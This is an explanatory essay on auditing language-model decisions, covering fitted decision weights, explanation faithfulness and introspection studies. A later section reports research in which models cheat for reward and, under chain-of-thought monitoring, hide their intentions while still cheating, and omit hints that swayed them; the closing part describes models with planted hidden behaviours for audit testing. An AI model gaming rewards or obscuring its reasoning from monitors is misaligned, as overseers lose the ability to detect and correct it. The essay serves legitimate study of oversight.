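Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, described each judge with a weighted sum:

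J = A₁X₁ + A₂X₂ + … + AₖXₖ

Here J is the judgment, each X is one piece of information in numerical form, and each A is its weight. Two of Hoffman's judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from profiles containing nine pieces of information each. On profiles that Hoffman had not used to fit the weights, the formulas' predictions correlated 0.94 and 0.84 with the judges' ratings. When the judges rated the same profiles again several days later, their new ratings correlated 0.88 and 0.84 with their earlier ones. Each formula therefore predicted the judge's ratings about as well as the judge's own earlier ratings did.

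Experts often believe their reasoning is more complicated than a weighted sum. A psychologist who rated people's sociability said some pairs of traits counted only when both were extreme. A formula that included such pairs correlated 0.88 with his ratings, while a weighted sum reached 0.91. But a researcher who fails to find an interaction may only have tried the wrong one. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* reanalyses clinicians' judgments of mental disorder, which earlier researchers had described with weighted sums, and reports nonlinear formulas that fit better.

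Hoffman warned that even perfect prediction would not reveal a judge's mental process. If X + Y predicts every judgment, so does √(X² + Y² + 2XY), because the two formulas always give the same number when X and Y are positive. The judge might be using either formula or neither, and no set of judgments could show which. Hoffman compared this to calcite and aragonite, minerals with the same chemical formula but different crystal structures. Like the chemical formula, a weighted sum can be correct without describing the underlying structure.

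In real files, considerations also tend to occur together, like the licence and the association membership. In one of Hoffman's examples, a second piece of information has no correlation with the judgments but a correlation of 0.71 with the first. Standard regression gives the two weights of 0.80 and −0.57, even if the judge never saw the second. Experiments on language models usually avoid this problem, as TREPAN did, by inventing cases in which the considerations vary independently.

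Accurate predictions are also weak evidence for particular weights, because models with different weights can predict about equally well (the Rashomon set). *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* reports that an equally weighted combination of three measures of students' records correlated 0.48 with later faculty ratings. Weights fitted to half the students predicted the ratings of new students less well than equal weights did.

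### From choices to weights

For a choice between two options, researchers often assume that

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·d))

Here d lists the differences between A and B on each consideration, and w lists the weights. w·d is the sum of the differences, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose a hiring model gives a licence a weight of 1.2 and each year of experience a weight of 0.4. Applicant A has a licence and applicant B doesn't, but A has two years less experience. Then w·d is 1.2 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4, so the model has a 60% chance of choosing A. In practice a researcher starts with hundreds of the model's choices and uses a program to find the weights that make those choices most probable.

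The estimated weights depend on both how much each consideration matters and how random the choices are. A second model with weights of 2.4 and 0.8 would choose A 69% of the time. In both models a licence is worth three years of experience, so they make the same trade-offs, but the second makes them more consistently. The temperature setting, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens, has exactly this effect on a model that answers with a single token, and halving it doubles every weight. If a weighted sum predicts every choice correctly, no set of weights fits best, because doubling them always improves the fit.

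Dividing one weight by another removes the randomness. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, showed three models a mock shop page with eight products and randomly varied their positions, badges, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. Each model made nearly 4,000 choices. GPT-4.1's weight was 8.30 for each star of rating and −1.61 for the logarithm of the price. An extra 0.1 stars therefore added 0.83 to a product's score, and the seller could multiply the price by exp(0.83/1.61), or about 1.67, before losing that advantage. The same calculation gives comparable figures for all three models:

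| Advantage | Price rise that cancels it: Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 more stars | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 113% | 91% | 17% |

An auditor could read this table without training in machine learning. It shows that two of the three models would pay about double for a product because of its position on the page. The formula's pseudo-R², a measure of fit that is 0 for a useless formula and approaches 1 for a perfect one, was between 0.42 and 0.51, so much of the models' behaviour remains unexplained.

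### Weights in hiring, medicine and ethics

In the largest hiring experiment, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026, *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*) paired 10,800 invented freelancer profiles with 16 project descriptions and had Gemini 2.0 Flash score all 172,800 pairs on a ten-point scale. They then measured how much each departure from a strong candidate's profile changed the score.

| Change to the candidate | Effect on the score |
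|---|---|
| Less experience than the project requires | −2.25 |
| No track record on the platform | −1.2 |
| Skills far from those required | −0.7 |
| Wants remote work when the project is on site | −0.5 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| Woman's name instead of a man's | +0.002 (not significant) |

A simple sum of these effects accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. A random forest, which combines many decision trees and can capture interactions, accounted for 93%. Both figures measure fit to the data used to build the models, not accuracy on new candidates. But the design covered every combination of the chosen attributes, so a large interaction between them would have been hard to miss. This is good evidence that a scorecard can summarise how one model scores one kind of candidate.

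The sum worked partly because the researchers gave each daily rate its own weight. The model penalised freelancers for charging too little as well as too much, so a single weight per euro would have averaged out the two penalties.

In medicine, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, measured how models weigh a missed emergency against an unnecessary hospital visit. If C₁ is the cost of a missed emergency and C₂ the cost of an unnecessary visit, the cheapest policy on average is to send a patient to hospital whenever

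probability of an emergency > C₂ / (C₁ + C₂)

If a missed emergency counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. The researchers gave 1,248 case descriptions to 18 configurations of six models. They asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate conversation, for a recommendation. They then calculated the ratio between the weights of the two errors that best explained the recommendations. This method recovers only the ratio, for the same reason as in the licence example.

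The ratios varied widely between models and with the amount of reasoning a model did before answering. The researchers also told the models which ratio to use and checked whether the measured ratio matched it. The match was close for GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning. For Claude models, the measured ratio moved in the right direction but not far enough, and for GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models without reasoning, it barely moved. This is a useful check on the method because the measured weight usually changed when the researchers changed the real priority.

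However, most of the models gave poorly calibrated probabilities. If a model refers every patient it gives more than a 20% chance of needing emergency care, its cost ratio appears to be 4. But if half the patients at that threshold actually need emergency care, the same referrals correspond to a ratio of 1.

Weights on moral values are harder to measure because people disagree about which values are at stake. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two defensible options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or letting them leave. Labels showed whether each option promoted or violated autonomy, beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Twelve models answered each dilemma ten times, and 25 American physicians answered once. The physicians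 as a group gave autonomy 43.7% of the total weight, while four models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, gave it between 6.1% and 12.8%.

These percentages depend on the constant, 0.262, used to convert the fitted weights into shares. For example, fitted weights of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 would give the first value a 54% share, but only 32% if the constant were 1. The labels matter even more. When other physicians relabelled the dilemmas, the most important value stayed the same for only 6 of the 12 models, and the full order of the four values stayed the same for only 2. The comparison with physicians changed less, with mostly the same models closest to the panel and furthest from it.

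Another common test uses the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models up to 10,000 scenarios each and measured the effects of nine factors, such as age and social status. A factor's effect is the average change in the probability of a choice when only that factor changes. If a model spares a group 70% of the time when its members are young and 45% when they are elderly, the effect of age is 25 percentage points.

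*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, reports that larger models mostly share people's preferences in these dilemmas but exaggerate them, applying them almost deterministically. Some of this could be because the models' choices are less random. If people spare the larger group 70% of the time and a model does so 95% of the time, the fitted weights are 0.85 for people and 2.94 for the model, even if both rank all nine factors in the same order.

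### Simple sums and branches

In a decision tree, unlike a scorecard, a consideration should stop mattering on some branches. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, looked for such patterns in more than 80,000 trials in which 17 models shopped on a realistic website. When the two products on offer could differ in both rating and price, a higher rating raised OpenAI's o3 model's chance of choosing a product by 78 percentage points, and a lower price raised it by 15. When the ratings were equal, the effect of price rose to 83 points. The researchers infer that the models follow a hierarchy, comparing ratings first and using price when ratings don't settle the choice.

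Fixed weights could produce almost the same numbers. Suppose a rating advantage is worth 4.1 and a price advantage 2.4. The formula then gives a better-rated product a 99.8% chance of being chosen if it is also cheaper (a score of 6.5) and 84.6% if it is more expensive (a score of 1.7), a difference of 15 percentage points. With equal ratings, the chances are 91.7% for the cheaper product and 8.3% for the other, a difference of 83 points. The weight on price is the same in both cases, but price has less effect in the first because the rating advantage already makes the better-rated product very likely to be chosen.

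To tell the two rules apart, a researcher needs cases where one option has a better rating and the other has several smaller advantages. Enough smaller advantages will outweigh the rating in a weighted sum, but never in a strict tree that tests ratings first.

Other results support branching more strongly. Cherep and colleagues varied the size of the gaps and found that even doubling the price had only a modest effect, as if the models were mostly testing which product was cheaper. Adding a sentence about the user had a much larger effect. When the prompt said the user was on a tight budget, price largely determined the choice. This is close to a layered weighting in which the user's stated priority is the first test. Because the priority appears in the prompt, an auditor could estimate separate weights for each priority.

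In the freelancer experiment, by contrast, interactions were small. For example, the penalty for too little experience was 0.071 points smaller for men with Arabic names, about 3% of the full penalty. The tasks may explain the difference, since Gemini scored freelancers one at a time and the shopping agents chose between products.

### How far the weights shift

The weights a researcher measures can depend on whether the model gives a score or a yes-or-no decision. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four open models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs, adding or removing one to three qualifications at a time. When the models gave scores from 0 to 100, the required qualifications had detectably different effects in 39 of the 56 combinations of job and model. When the models answered only "shortlist" or "reject", the number fell to 15. In one case, removing three required qualifications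 lowered MiniMax-M3's average score for a software engineer from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the applicant every time, so a researcher who recorded only the decisions would have given those qualifications no weight.

Asking for comparisons instead of scores introduces a bias from the order of the options. All four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, picked it less than half the time when it came first. The order effect was even larger in the shopping experiments for one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, which favoured the first product it viewed by about 90 points, whatever the ratings and prices. Thirty human participants showed a difference of only 4 points, which was not statistically significant. Randomising the order keeps this bias out of the other weights, but the order can still affect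 an individual applicant's decision. Telling a model to ignore position made little difference in the tests by Allouah and colleagues.

Rewording matters less, at least in the medical dilemmas. Three models changed their answers in 3% of cases when Chandak and colleagues asked again, in under 9% when they paraphrased the case, and in 23% when they reversed its ethical content. The models were therefore responding mostly to substance. However, *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) found that models from four companies most often favoured care and fairness, but that their moral preferences were not robust.

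*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that models make systematically different moral judgments in different languages, and that translation alone doesn't explain this. Weights measured in English may therefore be wrong for applications in Hindi.

Context can shift the weights in ways that look sensible. When a project was remote, Gemini put more weight on skills, experience and reputation, perhaps because a client can't supervise remote work directly. The effects of model updates are harder to anticipate. Allouah and colleagues found that when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring the bottom row of the page to favoring the top row, so an audit of the preview's row preference would have been wrong for the release.

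### When weights are enough for an audit

Many audits don't require knowing how a model works internally. An auditor can test the model directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues suggest, for example to find out whether names affect scores. Allouah and colleagues suggest that developers or evaluators publish "choice profiles" showing how each shopping agent responds to price, position, ratings and badges. A hospital could go further by taking only the probability from a model and applying its own threshold, as Yamin and colleagues propose. The weight on missed emergencies would then be a written policy that anyone could check.

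This reply is strong when the decision is narrow and the conditions stay fixed. The audit should use the same model version, prompt, language and answer format as the real system, and it should test the weights on cases not used to fit them. Hoffman tested weights this way with human judges in 1960, but the fit figures from the freelancer and shopping experiments show how well the weights match the data used to fit them.

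Average weights can still mislead about an individual. Roy and colleagues found no significant overall effect of surnames associated with India's protected castes and tribes. But on one weakened IT résumé, GPT-OSS-120B scored "Pooja Nadar" 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78. Duraisamy is not in the protected group of surnames. The researchers chose this pair afterwards from many comparisons, so the gap may reflect chance. An applicant in that position would still need a test of her own application.

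The weights also don't show which steps led to the decision, because they can match the model's choices closely (high fidelity) without reflecting how it made them (faithfulness). Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, similarly distinguishes between predicting a human decision, giving a plausible reason for it, and explaining it. A model's own statement of its weights doesn't provide the missing explanation unless someone checks it against the model's choices.

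A table of weights also covers only the considerations that someone thought to vary. In the shopping study, an AI system rewrote one product's description while its price, rating and badges stayed the same, and the product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Rare considerations are even easier to miss. Suppose a hiring model rejects anyone who mentions having sued an employer, and one application in a thousand mentions this. A random sample of 500 applications would include none of these about 61% of the time, and the fitted weights could then predict every decision in the sample. To find the rule, an auditor would have to guess what to vary or find evidence of the rule inside the model.

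## Whether models' own explanations match what drove their decisions

The easiest way to get reasons for a decision is to ask the model that made it. A hiring model can write "rejected because the applicant has no licence", which anyone can read. A model can explain its answer afterwards, or it can write out its reasoning before answering, which is called a chain of thought. Both kinds of explanation often leave out considerations that changed the decision. Researchers have trained models to state their decision weights fairly accurately, but only for simple choices between two options.

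### How to test an explanation

An explanation can fail by omitting a factor that affected the decision or by citing one that didn't. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) calls these failures incompleteness and unsoundness. Researchers mostly look for them in three ways.

The simplest is to plant a hint. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a remark that favours one option, such as "I keep coming back to B". If the model switches to B, the remark probably caused the switch, and an honest explanation should mention it. Some answers would have switched by chance, so the score includes a correction:

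score = (share of switched answers whose explanations name the hint) / α

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that allows for chance switches. If explanations name the hint in 20 of 100 switched answers and α is 0.8, the score is 25%.

Editing the considerations in a real question tests more than a hint test, which covers only the hint. In an example that Luo and colleagues take from work by Matton and others, GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it preferred the woman 74% of the time. With the genders swapped and everything else unchanged, it preferred the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time, up from 26% (an effect of 0.44). None of the explanations gave gender as a reason.

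The researcher then compares each consideration's effect with how often explanations cite it. In this table, the effects of skills and age are invented to complete the example:

| Consideration | Effect on the choice | Share of explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Traits and skills | 0.30 | 85% |
| Age | 0.05 | 62% |
| Gender | 0.44 | 0% |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.58. A value near 1 would mean that the explanations cite considerations in line with their effects. This test can detect both kinds of failure, since the explanations here cite age far too often and gender far too little.

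Researchers can also alter the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an early study of Claude models in which researchers cut the chain of thought short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. Suppose a hiring model writes "she has no licence, so I should reject her", and a researcher changes "no licence" to "a licence" and lets the model finish. If the model now shortlists her, the sentence influenced the decision. If it still rejects her, the result is less clear, because the model may have relied on the application, which still shows no licence.

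Because these tests measure different things, an explanation can pass one and fail another. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) ranked models' explanations by two recent measures of faithfulness and found that the measures can disagree substantially. A law that required "faithful explanations" without naming a test would let companies choose one they pass.

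### What explanations leave out

In 2023, Miles Turpin and others drew attention to the problem by asking models about two people who differ in one attribute, such as age, race or disability. Each question asked for something its text didn't state. In one, two women sit on a conference panel, one of them in a wheelchair, and the model has to say which of them knew her material. According to Luo and colleagues' summary, social stereotypes sometimes influenced the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention those stereotypes.

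In 2025, Anthropic found that two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, often failed to mention hints that had changed their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports mention rates as low as 25% for some types of hint. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before they answer, so there had been some hope that these models would reveal more of what influenced them.

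More recent results depend heavily on whether researchers read the chain of thought or the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* used a keyword search to look for acknowledgments of the hint in the outputs of open reasoning models, and found them in 87.5% of the chains of thought but 28.6% of the final answers. A rejected applicant shown only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint, while an auditor who could read the chain of thought often would.

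Luo and colleagues found much lower rates in two open models. Explanations gave the hint as a reason for the answer in 22.5% of influenced answers for Qwen3.5-9B and 12% for Gemma-4-12B. Part of the difference comes from this stricter definition, since a keyword search counts any mention of the hint, even "The user suggested B, but B is wrong."

The researchers also told the models to ignore any opinion in the question. When the hint still changed the answer, Qwen's explanations now mentioned it only 1.9% of the time, and Gemma's never did. The instruction probably made the hint less influential overall, because other measures of faithfulness improved. But telling a hiring model to ignore age could similarly remove age from its explanations without removing all of age's influence on its decisions.

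*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to treating every omission as proof that the reasoning is unfaithful. Its experiments use hints, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and it argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This seems right, but a faithful explanation can still be incomplete. Suppose a recruiter's note says "I liked her", and the model then writes two sentences about the applicant's experience and shortlists her. Those sentences may have contributed to the decision, even if the model wouldn't have written them without the note. The explanation would still fail an audit for completeness, because the other applicants would want to know about the note.

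### Removing what the explanation doesn't mention

Luo and colleagues propose a way to stop hidden influences without having to find them. Their method changes the answer to fit the explanation:

1. The model answers the question and explains its answer.
2. A second model lists the considerations in the question and marks the ones that the explanation cites as reasons.
3. The second model deletes the other considerations from the question.
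4. The first model answers the shortened question in a new conversation, and the user sees only this answer and its explanation.

In the nursing example, the explanation doesn't mention gender, so the second model removes the candidates' genders before asking again so that gender can't influence the new answer.

The researchers measured the results in two ways. One is the correlation between effects and citations described above. The other is whether an explanation helps an independent model predict what the first model will answer to a slightly different question:

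gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If the predictor is right 60% of the time without the explanation and 68% with it, the gain is 0.08/0.4 = 0.2. A negative gain means the explanation made predictions worse.

| Measure on questions with hints | Model | Ordinary answers | Told to ignore opinions | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between effects and citations | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
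| | Gemma-4-12B | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Gain in predicting answers | Qwen3.5-9B | −0.08 | −0.03 | 0.21 |
| | Gemma-4-12B | −0.19 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Removal clearly worked on these questions, but they were an easy case, with one planted hint that no answer needed. On 100 of the questions about stereotypes, the correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.82 for Gemma and from 0.73 to 0.80 for the larger Qwen3.5-27B, and it hardly changed for Qwen3.5-9B. The margins of error overlapped in every case. Removal cut the number of hidden influences from 12 to 6 for Qwen3.5-27B. The number didn't fall for Qwen3.5-9B, because that model cited different considerations each time it answered the same question. The method therefore deleted different things on each run and created about as many hidden influences as it removed.

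The method also gives an auditor no information about the original decision. It produces a new decision that gender is less likely to have influenced, without adding "gender" to the explanation. That could help an employer who wants fairer decisions in future, but not an applicant who wants to know why a model rejected her last year.

The explanation may also omit something that ought to matter. If a model rejected an applicant for lacking a licence but its explanation mentioned only a weak written test, the second model would delete the licence information, and the new answer could put an unlicensed nurse on the shortlist. Deleting a consideration can also leave traces of it elsewhere in the application. Luo and colleagues point out that their method treats considerations as independent, but an application without a stated gender may still mention a women's college.

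### Training explanations to match the answer

Instead of changing the answer, researchers can train the model to write better explanations. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, measured which words in a question had the most influence on a model's answer, then which words had the most influence on its explanation. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the order is identical:

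correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (m(m² − 1))

Here m is the number of words. If four words rank 1, 2, 3, 4 for the answer and 1, 3, 2, 4 for the explanation, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

The real correlations were much lower. Two Llama models wrote five explanations for each of their answers to common-sense and science questions. For the larger model on one dataset, the correlation averaged 0.32 for the best of the five explanations and 0.05 for the worst. Asking the same model again can therefore produce an explanation that draws on quite different evidence. Explanations of correct answers had no higher correlations than explanations of wrong ones, so an auditor can't take a correct answer as a sign that the reasons given for it are genuine.

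Admoni and colleagues then trained the models to prefer the best explanation in each set to the worst. The models' explanations matched their answers better after this training, with no loss of accuracy, and the improvement carried over to other datasets. But the researchers measured influence with two methods, LIME and a version of integrated gradients, and a model that improved on one didn't necessarily improve on the other.

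That is a serious limit, because both methods can give misleading weights. Training may have taught the models to score well on one measuring tool. Even a perfect match would show only that the answer and the explanation drew on the same words, and an explanation can draw on a word while denying that it mattered, as in "I gave no importance to her address."

Luo and colleagues mention two other recent approaches. Hase and Potts train models to write reasoning that helps another model predict the first model's answers to altered questions. Jia and others intervene during training so that information has to pass through the written reasoning to reach the answer. The first approach is closer to what an auditor needs, since a rejected applicant usually wants to know what would have changed the decision.

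### Asking a model for its weights

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether a model can report explicit decision weights. Unlike the experiments above, theirs asked the model for numbers.

The researchers first needed weights that nobody could guess, so they invented 100 customers and gave each one five random weights between −100 and 100. Each customer made one type of purchase. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. A customer always compared two options on the same five attributes, which the researchers put on a common scale, and chose the option with the higher weighted sum. Suppose Macbeth's weight is 100 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, and the other attributes are equal. A flat that scores 0.8 for height and 0.9 for area gets 80 − 36 = 44. A flat that scores 0.5 and 0.2 gets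 50 − 8 = 42, so Macbeth chooses the first. A model that relied on common sense would wrongly predict that he likes large flats.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each customer, 5,000 in all. The training examples never stated the weights. The experiment then had three stages:

1. Measure the weights the models used. Each model made 50 new choices for each customer, and the researchers estimated its weights from those choices, as in the shopping and hiring experiments.
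2. Ask for the weights. The researchers gave the model a new pair of options and asked how heavily it was weighting each attribute, without asking for a choice. They did this ten times for each customer and averaged the answers. Every question was in a separate conversation, so the model couldn't look back at its choices.
3. Train the models to report. The researchers fine-tuned each model on the correct weights for half of the customers, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

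| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights the model used and the random weights behind its training | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported and used weights, before training in reporting | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reported and used weights, after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models, which had never seen the customers' choices, gave weights that had almost no correlation with the ones the fine-tuned models used (0.10 and −0.01). The fine-tuned models had therefore learned their weights from examples of choices rather than guessing them from general knowledge, and they could state them as numbers although nobody had trained them to do so. Among people, the highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of between reported and actual weights is about 0.80.

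A correlation of 0.74 is still far too low for auditing individual weights. If the weights a model uses are spread evenly between −100 and 100, the typical error in each reported weight is about 39 points. If they follow a bell curve instead, the reported weight has the wrong sign about a quarter of the time, such as when a model reports that it favoured something it actually counted against an applicant. At a correlation of 0.54, the sign is wrong about a third of the time.

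A correlation can also fail to detect errors that shift every weight by the same amount. If a model uses weights of 50, −20 and 10 but reports 80, 10 and 40, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the second factor is a disadvantage in the model's decisions and an advantage in its report.

The researchers also tested whether the skill extends to preferences they hadn't trained into the models. They invented 100 new customers making new types of purchase, so the models had to infer from their earlier training what, say, Jean Valjean would want in a breakfast cereal. Training in reporting raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The skill therefore generalises to new choices, but this result is weaker evidence that the reports are based on the models' own weights. A model's existing preferences largely follow common sense, so a report based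 on common sense would often be right as well.

Every choice in these experiments also came from one fixed weighted sum. Plunkett and colleagues didn't test a layered weighting, where the model would have to report different weights for each branch. They say they haven't tested whether the skill extends beyond choices between options with several attributes.

### Whether the report comes from the decision process

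Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning on the choices might have separately trained the models to state matching weights. The reports would then be correct without depending on whatever produces the choices, and they could stop matching the choices if later training changed only one of them.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, call a report grounded if it arises from the process it describes. They repeated the experiment on open models from the Qwen3 family, which allowed them to examine the internals. Every size of model learned to make the choices well, but accurate reports were much rarer. Only the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, came to report the random weights, and it did so late in training:

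| Point in training (32-billion-parameter model) | Used weights and target weights | Reported weights and used weights |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model's choices improved modestly between these two points, but its reports went from nearly useless to quite accurate, a change that someone watching only the choices would have missed. For the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reported weights correlated negatively with the weights they used, so random guesses would have been a better guide. Atkinson and colleagues don't know why the correlation was negative.

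The researchers suggest that the largest model improved because it stored the preferences in earlier layers, perhaps because the parts of the model that put information into words can use the preferences only if they are available early enough. When the researchers switched off the fine-tuning layer by layer, the accurate version's preferences depended on layers five or six places earlier than the inaccurate version's. In a further experiment that supports this explanation, a 14-billion-parameter model reported poorly when they fine-tuned all 40 of its layers, but markedly better when they fine-tuned only the first 10, 15 or 20.

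The researchers then looked for a sign of grounding that doesn't require reading the report. They built 32 pairs of models, each pair trained on the same new customer's choices. One model in each pair reported its weights accurately and the other didn't. For each model, they estimated how much every part of the newly trained parameters contributed to its choices and, separately, to its reports. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 means identical.

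To check this, they kept only the parts that mattered most for one task, turned off the rest of the newly trained parts, and tested the model on the other task. Inaccurate models needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as accurate ones to recover the same share of the effect. Choices and reports therefore share more parts in the accurate models.

This is a promising way to check a model's explanations, because it would work even if nobody could verify the report. At present it can distinguish accurate models from inaccurate ones only as groups, because scores vary widely among the accurate models and some fall within the range of the inaccurate ones. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score may be giving correct reports that aren't grounded. The method has been tried only on weighted sums of five attributes, where the right answer was known.

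Other tests of whether models can observe their own processing have been less encouraging. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), researchers altered the internal computation of eight open models and asked the models whether anything had changed. The models' reports were no more accurate than guessing. Simple probes of the same activations detected the changes with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, so the activations contained information that the reports didn't reflect. A model fine-tuned for the task detected the changes almost perfectly. As with weights, models seem to need the right training to report what is happening inside them.

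In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question even some of the positive results. In earlier experiments, models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations, which looked like self-knowledge. Singh and colleagues showed that a simple classifier could predict those labels equally well from the words in the input, without access to the later activations. In other experiments, Claude models could sometimes detect that researchers had inserted a concept into their activations. Singh and colleagues tried this test on four open models and added cases where only the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. The models often reported these as insertions too, so they may have been responding to anything unusual.

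For introspection, Singh and colleagues want evidence that a model represents its own internal states as such, and they note that Plunkett's models may be drawing on stored knowledge about themselves. An auditor doesn't need such a high standard, because a report from stored knowledge is good enough if it changes whenever the decision process changes. Researchers can test this by retraining the model's preferences and asking again.

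### Pressure on written reasoning

Training can also make explanations worse if developers penalise a model for what it writes in its chain of thought. They may be tempted to do this when the chain of thought mentions a shortcut, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. Models sometimes learn these shortcuts because developers reward them for completing tasks.

A penalty for mentioning shortcuts, meant to favour honest work, can instead favour taking shortcuts without mentioning them. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point, honest work earns an average of 0.6, and a model loses 0.5 points for mentioning a shortcut. A model that takes the shortcut and mentions it gets 0.5, which is less than it would get for honest work, but a model that takes the shortcut without mentioning it gets the full point.

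*CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, reports that a small amount of training against a monitor of the chain of thought made models behave better. With too much of it, the models wrote reasoning that hid their intentions and still cheated at a significant rate. The paper suggests that developers may have to accept somewhat worse behaviour to keep the reasoning readable.

Training may make a model's chain of thought less revealing even if it never penalises the chain of thought directly. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports that in simple environments, when a model was penalised for mentioning in its final output that it had cheated, its chain of thought stopped mentioning it too. A company has obvious reasons to train its hiring model not to tell applicants anything embarrassing, and that training could also remove the embarrassing considerations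 from the reasoning that auditors read.

Developers can also train against the chain of thought by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that Anthropic's repeated accidents leave a misleading picture of current models, because researchers may miss misbehaviour or mistake deliberate misbehaviour for an error. If a developer uses an affected model's reasoning to start training the next one, the problem could carry over. The post also notes that preserving readable reasoning wasn't a priority for Anthropic because the company doesn't currently rely on it much when arguing that its models are safe.

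Design changes could have a similar effect without any penalty. According to *anthropic has some alignment problems*, The Information reported in 2026 that OpenAI was using recurrent depth, in which a model runs some of its layers repeatedly before it writes the next token. This lets the model do more of its reasoning without putting it into words. The report said this hadn't been a problem in practice with OpenAI's Astra model. But a chain of thought can reveal less as a model gets better at working without it, even if everything in it is true.

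### Reasoning that a model needs to write down

One reply to these worries is that a model can't easily fake reasoning that it depends on. A model that has to write out intermediate results to solve a long calculation will usually get the wrong answer if those results are false. An auditor could then trust the written steps on hard problems, where a mistake or a hidden plan might do the most damage.

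There is some evidence that models' explanations match what drove their decisions. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, discusses an experiment in which two Gemini models couldn't disguise their reasoning on difficult science questions without a significant loss of accuracy.

However, the argument applies only to steps that a model has to write, not to omissions, because leaving out a hint or a stereotype doesn't make the problem harder to solve. In the experiments with penalised outputs, models left out even information that was relevant to completing the task. In OpenAI's experiments, models went on cheating while hiding their intentions, which shows that a model may not need the honest reasoning at all if there is an easier way to get the reward.

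Difficulty also depends on the model. Even if a model in 2025 had to write out its steps to solve a problem, a stronger one may not, particularly if it can do more computation before each token. Evidence from older models is therefore a poor guide to how much a current model has to write down.

Many of the decisions people want to audit aren't hard in this sense. The employer's procedure requires two tests and a sum of three products, which a large model could probably do without writing anything down. An auditor can check this by running the model on the same applications with and without written reasoning. If 98 of 100 decisions stay the same, the model didn't need the written reasoning to reach them, and the auditor can't trust the reasons it wrote on the grounds that the task was hard.

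## What interpretability contributes to real audits and legal explanations

So far, interpretability tools have mainly given auditors clues about what to check. The firmest findings in Anthropic's 2026 incident investigations came from changing what a model read and counting what it did next. European and American laws on automated decisions don't require a full decision tree with weights, although a short list of reasons leaves some important questions unanswered.

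### Searching for planted behaviour

To test an audit method fairly, researchers need a model whose hidden behaviour they already know. *AuditBench* (2026) supplies 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours planted in it. An investigator model questions the target model over several turns and then predicts its hidden behaviour. Researchers can give the investigator different tools, from prompting methods to interpretability methods that read the target's activations.

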